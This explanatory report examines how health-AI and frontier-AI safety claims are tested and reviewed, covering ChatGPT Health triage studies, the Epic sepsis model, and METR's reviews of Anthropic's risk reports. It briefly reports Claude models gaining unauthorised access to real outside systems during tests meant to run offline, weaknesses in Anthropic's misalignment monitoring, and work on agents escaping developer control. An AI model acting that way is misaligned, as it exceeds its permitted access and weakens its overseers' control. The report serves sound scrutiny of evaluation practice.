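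A trial that could settle the question would need about 139,000 patients, the co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR. A standard calculation for detecting a 13% reduction gives a similar figure, about 128,000, if the number of patients per clinician stays the same. Penda could not get enough data by running the same trial for longer. On the trial's own assumptions about how similar one clinician's patients are, its 103 clinicians could never provide as much information as 19,000 unrelated patients, and the calculation requires the equivalent of 85,000. A large enough trial would need at least 470 clinicians, which means recruiting several other clinic networks, and the developer would probably replace the model before the trial ended.

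## Independent tests of products already declared safe

Penda took part in both studies of its tool. More often, outsiders test a finished product independently, choosing their own cases and standards, and get a worse result than its maker did. Sometimes the two results conflict, but they can both be correct when they measure different things.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can use a person's medical records. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. The company also evaluated the model on HealthBench, its own test, which covers whether answers correctly tell people how urgently to seek care. The announcement gave no figure for how often the product misjudged an emergency.

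Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began to measure this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with findings such as laboratory results and once with only symptoms and history. The researchers wrote 16 variants of each of the resulting 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion, and whether there was a barrier to care such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D).

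Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, set the correct levels, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. They agreed very closely (kappa = 0.90), but one of them had compiled the guidelines that all three used, which probably made agreement easier.

The headline result of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* was that ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The supplement shows that this was 33 of 64 responses, all from only two scenarios.

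| Emergency | Under-triaged, with clinical findings | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack not fully relieved by an inhaler | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% figure excludes the last row, which the researchers added during peer review. Including it would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails people in real emergencies, because the scenarios were not a random sample of them. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer also objected that changing details like race hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses did not amount to 960 separate tests. The study found one emergency that ChatGPT Health usually misjudged, one that it sometimes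 misjudged and four that it always recognised.

Some news coverage made the results sound worse than they were. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the product told 65% of low-risk patients to seek immediate care. In fact, it mostly told them to book an ordinary appointment and sent none to the emergency department, as Healthcare Brew (2026) correctly reported. Digital Health also described a suffocating woman whom the product sent to a later appointment in 84% of attempts. But the study's asthma patient could still speak in full sentences, and the closest figure in the paper, 84.8%, is the share of missed emergencies that were asthma cases.

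### How the answer format changed the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. The researchers did instruct it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

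In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both affected triage results. They gave one variant of each vignette to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

| Wording | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
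|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

When answering in free text, the models typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours. They told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to be seen that day, check glucose and ketones at once, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The four-point scale has no level for "today", so the automated graders recorded this advice as C, the same level as an appointment in two days. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

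Models sometimes score better when they answer in free text. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, three models chose the emergency department in every run when they could answer freely, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to give a letter. OpenAI is therefore right that a forced letter is a poor measure of what its product would do in conversation. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would do better there, and OpenAI's launch announcement contained no results that could settle the question.

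Ramaswamy and colleagues argue instead that real users would describe their symptoms less clearly and get worse advice. They were more cautious in their reply to the reviewers, writing that the direction of any difference needed to be tested directly. Neither side has tested the product on whole conversations with patients.

OpenAI's objection is weaker against the study's results on suicide. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a patient reported thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the same message also included normal laboratory results. A user could easily paste in such results, and they have no bearing on the danger.

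The evidence is much weaker for the paper's further claim that the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind. By the supplement's counts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who mentioned a method and 25 of 128 (20%) to those who did not, so it was unreliable in both groups.

These results also describe an early version. The researchers tested a small GPT-5 model over three days in January, while OpenAI was still admitting users from a waiting list. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a release to US users in July, by which time the company had newer models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians found one newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed fewer warning signs or referrals than older models. The company also reported a 71% fall in responses flagged for factual problems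 in production traffic. It again gave no rate of under-triage, and a factually correct answer can still recommend waiting too long.

Later outside tests have found fewer missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded benchmarking study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%). The drop from 52% to 8% does not measure improvement, because the cases and the product were different. Users also cannot rely on a chatbot to signal its own mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergency cases and rated their confidence as high every time.

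### The Guardian's prompts

OpenAI said its October 2025 update to ChatGPT reduced substandard responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Soon after the announcement, the Guardian tested ChatGPT with several of its own prompts, which hinted at suicidal thoughts and asked for practical information that could help someone act on them. ChatGPT offered crisis contacts but in some cases also supplied the information.

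A handful of prompts can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. The Guardian's journalists chose prompts that seemed likely to expose a problem, and nobody knows how often real users write similar ones. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since a 65% reduction leaves 35% of failures in place. In OpenAI's own automated test, the updated model still failed in 9% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Someone who tried five independent prompts of that difficulty would have about a 38% chance of seeing at least one failure.

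The Guardian and OpenAI may also have applied different standards. An answer that gives both a helpline and dangerous information would pass a rubric that only requires a helpline, but fail one that also prohibits dangerous information. The prompts are most useful as test cases that a developer can add to a larger set and run on both the old and new versions.

### Chatbots with real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) compared how well chatbots did alone with how well ordinary people did when using them. The Oxford-led team used the same models and medical scenarios for both, which makes the results unusually easy to compare. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants read a scenario,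 then had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

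Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. When the researchers tested the models alone, they supplied the whole scenario, but participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and often left out important ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people who described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain received opposite advice about whether to seek emergency care.

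In most conversations, the models' replies included a relevant condition, but usually alongside other suggestions, and participants often didn't pick the right one. Someone who doesn't know which symptom is alarming also can't easily tell which suggestion to take seriously.

The models' high score when tested alone was only for naming conditions. Even with complete information, they chose the right level of care in little more than half of cases, so better communication could not have fixed everything. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people and did not reliably predict how real people would do. That is a reason for caution about safety tests that rely on simulated users, including VERA-MH and OpenAI's newer conversation tests.

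The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher score for a new model working alone would not show that people make better decisions with it, because GPT-4o also scored high alone and the people using it still did not make good decisions.

### The Epic sepsis model

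The same kind of dispute arose over an older form of AI. Epic Systems, whose medical records software many US hospitals use, supplied a model that repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported in internal documents that the model's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used in the silent trial of the kidney model, was 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

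Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which Epic advised customers to do before relying on alerts. Lowering the alert threshold could have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, and raising it could have done the reverse. But the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, so choosing a different threshold could not have raised it above 0.63.

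The definition and timing of sepsis are better explanations. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined its onset differently, and the model used information about treatment that doctors had already ordered. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics, the risk score can rise, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) measured this effect. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. With scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did little better than chance.

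In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changing the data it uses and its definition of onset, and advised hospitals to adapt it to their own patients. These changes addressed several of the critics' points. They also mean that the 2021 figures no longer apply to the model Epic supplies, and that each hospital's adapted version needs its own check.

### When the developer's objection holds

Developers usually object that an outside test was unrepresentative or that the product has since changed. Either objection can be valid, depending on what the test is meant to show.

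| Outside test | Was it unrepresentative? | Was it outdated? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Yes, as an estimate of how often it misses emergencies, but the banner failure stands | Yes for the current product, no for the one OpenAI launched |
| The Guardian's prompts | Yes, as an estimate of frequency, but the failures stand | No, the journalists tested the updated version |
| Bean and colleagues | Partly, because participants were not ill | Partly, because newer models may communicate better |
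| Epic sepsis model, 2021 | Only slightly, since it covered ordinary patients, though at one health system | Not at the time, but Epic has since changed the model |

The definition of failure deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of cases. In every emergency it missed in the study, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. If only advice to stay at home or wait for weeks counted as dangerous, the failure rate would be 0 of 64 instead of 33 of 64. That definition would be too lenient for ketoacidosis, which can become critical within hours, but OpenAI could have chosen it and truthfully reported the lower figure.

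The objection that a study tested an outdated version is easy to check when the outside researchers have published their cases, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did. The developer can run the same cases on the old and new versions, add the follow-up questions it says the study lacked, and publish both sets of answers. Outsiders often can't make this comparison themselves, because the developer may have withdrawn the version they tested by the time their study appears.

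## Unpublished internal results and outsiders who are allowed to see them

A developer has records of real use and scores for versions it never released, while an outside tester can see only how the product answers. Many safety claims rest on such *internal results*, findings whose data or methods outsiders cannot inspect. Readers have to trust the developer or someone the developer has allowed to see them.

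### What can be missing

Suppose the company with the health chat assistant announces that unsafe answers fell by half "in internal testing". How much of this claim readers can check depends on what the company withholds.

| What the company keeps back | What readers cannot do |
|---|---|
| The data, such as each doctor's verdicts | Recalculate the 50% or work out its confidence interval |
| The test cases | Judge whether the questions resemble real ones, or try them on another model |
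| The method | Find out who rated the answers and what counted as unsafe |
| The failed attempts | Tell whether 50% was the only result or the best of many |
| The whole result | Know that anyone ran the test |

Readers can spot some of these gaps, like the missing starting rate in OpenAI's May 2026 announcement. But they can't tell whether a company left out failed attempts, because an announcement with one good figure looks the same whether the company ran one test or thirty.

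Preparing records for an outsider can lead a developer to find bad results it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests that should have run offline. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

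### Selective reporting

Suppose the company tracks 20 measures of safety, such as missed emergencies and wrong doses, and its new version changes none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, chance makes an unchanged measure look significantly better 2.5% of the time and significantly worse another 2.5%. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

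The company therefore has a 40% chance of finding an improvement to announce, and the announcement would contain no false statement. The chance rises quickly with the number of measures.

| Unchanged measures | Chance of at least one "significant" improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 92% |

Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures. A model that misses fewer heart attacks will probably miss fewer strokes too. But a big developer can easily have more than 20 comparisons to choose from.

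Selective publication also exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the new version lowers the rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 9%, and the company tests each version on 1,000 answers. A drop must then be about 2.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the company publishes only significant results, any improvement it publishes will be more than two and a half times the real one.

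The best protection is to list every measure before testing and publish all the results, including those that got worse. OpenAI published an unfavourable result in August 2026, when it reported that failures on its simulated self-harm conversations had tripled. Readers can also demand stronger evidence for each measure, but only if they know how many the company tested. With 20 measures, lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25% reduces the chance of at least one false improvement from 40% to about 2.5%.

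### Definitions that change between measurements

When OpenAI announced its October 2025 update, it warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Developers have good reasons to revise their definitions, since they will find mistakes in a rubric and kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. But a revision can improve the measured results even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

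Suppose doctors mark 100 of the old version's 1,000 answers as unsafe, 40 of them only because they left out a helpline number. The developer then revises the rubric to treat a missing number as a matter of style. The new version gives 1,000 answers of exactly the same quality, but the doctors mark only 60 as unsafe under the revised rubric, so the developer can report a 40% reduction. Having the doctors mark both versions' answers under the revised rubric would prevent this error. Usually only the developer can arrange that, because only it has the old answers or can still run the old version.

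Definitions also change in claims about catastrophic risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports that make its own case about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) uses updated thresholds for two dangerous abilities: automating AI research and developing new biological or chemical weapons. The same model could meet one version of a threshold and miss the other, so readers who compare successive reports need to check the thresholds as well as the conclusions.

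### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything, though each reason applies to only part of a result. Anthropic argues that some information about its models would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Other reasons are to protect users' privacy and to prevent test leakage, in which published test cases end up in a model's training data.

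| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Users' conversations and medical details | Counts, failure rates, the rubric |
| Misuse | Working attacks, dangerous technical answers | How many attacks it tried and how many succeeded |
| Test leakage | Current test cases and their correct answers | How it chose the cases, how many it used, a few retired examples |
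| Trade secrets | Training methods, model architecture, computing power | Safety scores, sample sizes, who did the rating |

These reasons seldom justify withholding a starting failure rate or a sample size. If a company has already announced that unsafe answers fell by 52%, the counts behind that figure would hardly help a rival or an attacker. But unless a law requires more disclosure, the developer decides how broadly to apply each reason. It could, with some justification, call an embarrassing failure rate commercially sensitive.

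Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes, because assessing a risk can require the information that a company most wants to protect. A person familiar with negotiations between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that this had led to arguments and redactions, in a story NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

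A confidential review is a compromise in which the developer shows its evidence to outsiders who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they publish their judgement of it but not the evidence itself. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence this way several times.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's reviewers saw drafts of the report with and without redactions. Their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. In March 2026, for a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received text that the public could not read, this time five passages. Even this limited check is useful, because readers of a redacted document can't tell whether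 a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

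The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also criticised the wording, because the survey's title named the danger level that the answers would help to rule out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge such things accurately even with neutral wording, since its own trials had shown how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

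Five of the 16 at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring, even if some of them had also misread the question.

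The fifth person never answered the question directly. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a "no". METR suggested writing instead that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that anticipated the changes. METR advised readers to use the original review, which keeps the criticism of the miscount.

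The argument also had gaps that a better survey would not have filled. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research, without showing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also treated full automation as the danger point, but METR objected that AI could speed up progress enormously, for example by running all the experiments, while people still chose the overall direction.

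Despite these faults, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. The outside evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic wrote the report in February. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to rely on. METR's conclusion also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR published.

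*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests addressing the survey problem by having a third party question the staff. An outside interviewer could still get overconfident answers, but would have no stake in which respondents were questioned again.

In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's evidence, the August 2026 report's section on *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's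 safeguards and training. The low rating may therefore not hold for a more capable model. They also judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to the reviewers than the public evidence did. Each omission may have had a good reason, but together they gave the public too favourable a picture, and nobody outside could have known this without the review. The reviewers could report that the public evidence erred in Anthropic's favour without revealing the examples, which is probably the most useful thing a confidential review can do.

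### A report with its best evidence removed

METR's largest review of Anthropic's data shows the limits of this approach. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal documents and about 15 interviews with staff, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

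METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was slightly less reassuring than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had given earlier in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that the public had not seen.

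Access also helped METR discard bad evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because a whole company does not speed up by the same factor as the individuals in it. If Anthropic had published only the polls, readers could have formed an estimate several times too high.

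METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

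Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

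The argument for the redactions is plausible, because the risk and the trade secret are nearly the same thing. METR could not explain why it expects no serious obstacle to faster progress in the next year without describing the research that might run into one. But the same argument could be made if the hidden evidence were weak. METR's staff disagreed about some of the data, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Other researchers might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but they can't see it. Thezvi supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give a second group access to the full report.

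On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had concluded from such evidence in its August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out just over 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic really is advancing at twice its former speed, it would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 32 weeks.

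### Who may publish, redact or delay

OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models since before GPT-4's release. According to OpenAI, the testers apply their own methods to early versions, and for GPT-5 they examined areas such as deception and hacking ability. This access lets testers check what a model can do, but they can't check a claim based on a company's records without seeing those records, and companies have been much warier about showing them.

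They worry partly about leaks. An evaluator may work for several competing developers, and hackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and in May had probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

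The companies also worry about what the outsiders will publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what is published. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers were concerned the companies could use publication limits and their control of access to influence supposedly independent reviews.

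AI companies have set very different terms for outside reviewers. Anthropic could redact METR's reviews in May and October or block their publication entirely, but it did neither. For an OpenAI pilot that summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine an internal safety system for three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI's terms were stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said that it had fixed the faults affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, so the evidence for the fixes is also internal.

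On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. METR is in the third tier, and six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits, although Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture details when a question requires them.

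In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's May 2026 review | Anthropic's report and further non-public documents | Anthropic could veto or redact, and METR could disclose any redactions |
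| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's November 2026 review | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |
| OpenAI's summer 2026 pilot | Internal code and documents, some staff | The public got a broad summary, OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions |
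| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Evaluators need Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Evaluators need no approval, but Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment sees | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within a scope agreed for each | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

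A veto is the most dangerous of these powers because it can hide a whole result. METR limited this danger in its May review by keeping the right to tell people that the review was under way, so they could have noticed if a veto had kept the results from appearing. Delay can have much the same effect as a veto when models change every few months, because criticism published after the company has replaced the model will affect few decisions.

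When a report is redacted, readers most need to know whether the missing material affected its conclusions. Evaluators can easily tell them, and METR has done so several times. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions and said that none had affected the conclusions. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances.

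METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied the same practice to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assessed the risk of AI agents inside these companies escaping their developers' control, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore treat the report's published reasoning as nearly complete. The November report on acceleration contains the opposite statement, so readers should place less trust in the reasoning they can see there.

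### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. It is funded by donations, accepts no payment for its evaluations and, according to METR's *Updates*, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But it depends on AI companies for access to their models and for tokens, the units in which they meter use, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations.

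The companies also choose who reviews them. A reviewer who makes unwelcome findings risks losing the next invitation, and with it the access that gives its opinion most of its value. METR, for example, has accepted terms that include Anthropic's veto and OpenAI's ban on disclosing redactions. METR has said it wants future publication checks to cover only redactions. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

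Some critics think the new team is too small, whatever its terms. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell argues, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and will miss whatever they don't get to. In the same article, John Strand of the security firm Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

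Krell is right about the volume. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for security incidents, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer examination. Six people who each read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 13 working years to read them all. Anthropic used Claude for that stage. Evaluators will have to rely on automated searches too, perhaps using the models whose behaviour is in question.

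However, an audit can rely on a sample. At the same pace, six people could read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts in little more than a day. If they found no problem of a given kind, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 1,000. That would be enough to catch a fairly common failure that the company had overlooked or played down. It would reveal little about rare catastrophic behaviour, and it works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from complete records. The transcripts missing from Anthropic's first search show that even the company may not know where all its records are.

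Defenders of these reviews can cite METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, which are good evidence that METR reaches its own conclusions and that Anthropic tolerates criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, although Anthropic could have stopped both reviews. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would not have exposed a miscounted survey answer.

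But in all three reviews from May to November, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk. Criticism of the reasoning does a company little harm when the reviewer endorses the conclusion. The suggestion that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold was potentially more harmful, and Anthropic let METR publish that too. No reviewer in this series has yet told Anthropic that the danger from a model was too high, so nobody knows whether the company would then leave the important parts unredacted, or how readily it would invite the same reviewers back.

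## Reporting standards and legal duties behind a safety claim

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the terms on which outsiders could see their evidence, but reporting standards and laws come from outside the companies. Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose about a study. Laws limit what a company may claim, and some require it to have evidence before it makes the claim. Meeting the reporting standards doesn't guarantee that a company has enough evidence for its claim, and having enough evidence doesn't guarantee that it has met the standards. It might publish every detail of a study that is too weak to support its headline claim, or hold excellent evidence that nobody outside has seen.

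### What the standards require

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) explains each item. For pilots, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduces DECIDE-AI, which covers small studies of tools that advise clinicians about real patients.

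The third standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives AI developers 28 criteria for reporting on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria apply to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

| | CONSORT-AI, with the core CONSORT items | DECIDE-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Whether the people who assessed outcomes were blinded | How researchers defined and identified significant errors | Graders' qualifications, number, blinding and agreement, and how they settled disagreements |
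| Automated graders | No specific item | No specific item | Which model did the grading, its instructions, and any check against human graders |
| Model version | The version used and whether it changed during the trial | The version, each change, the reason for it and its effect on results | The exact version tested, its active safeguards, and whether it matches the released one |
| Errors | An analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for not doing one | How often errors occurred, their causes and their effect on patients | Uncertainty in the scores and the number of test runs |
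| Human involvement | Users' expertise and how the AI's output affected decisions | Users' training, and when and why they rejected the AI's advice | Human experts' scores on the same test, or a reason for having none |

Of the three checklists, only STREAM has a criterion on how often raters agreed. Researchers can complete the other two without revealing that their raters agreed little more often than by chance.

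DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional and accepts changes to the tool during a study. Vasey and colleagues reasonably argue that early studies are usually too small to compare outcomes, and that they let developers fix a tool before a larger trial. But a vendor can report such a pilot in full and still have no evidence that its product is safer than what it replaced.

DECIDE-AI and STREAM both point out that complete reporting is different from good testing. In STREAM's sample text, three graders discuss each disagreement and drop the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. A developer who reported this procedure would earn full credit for describing its grading, even though the dropped responses might include the best evidence of a dangerous ability.

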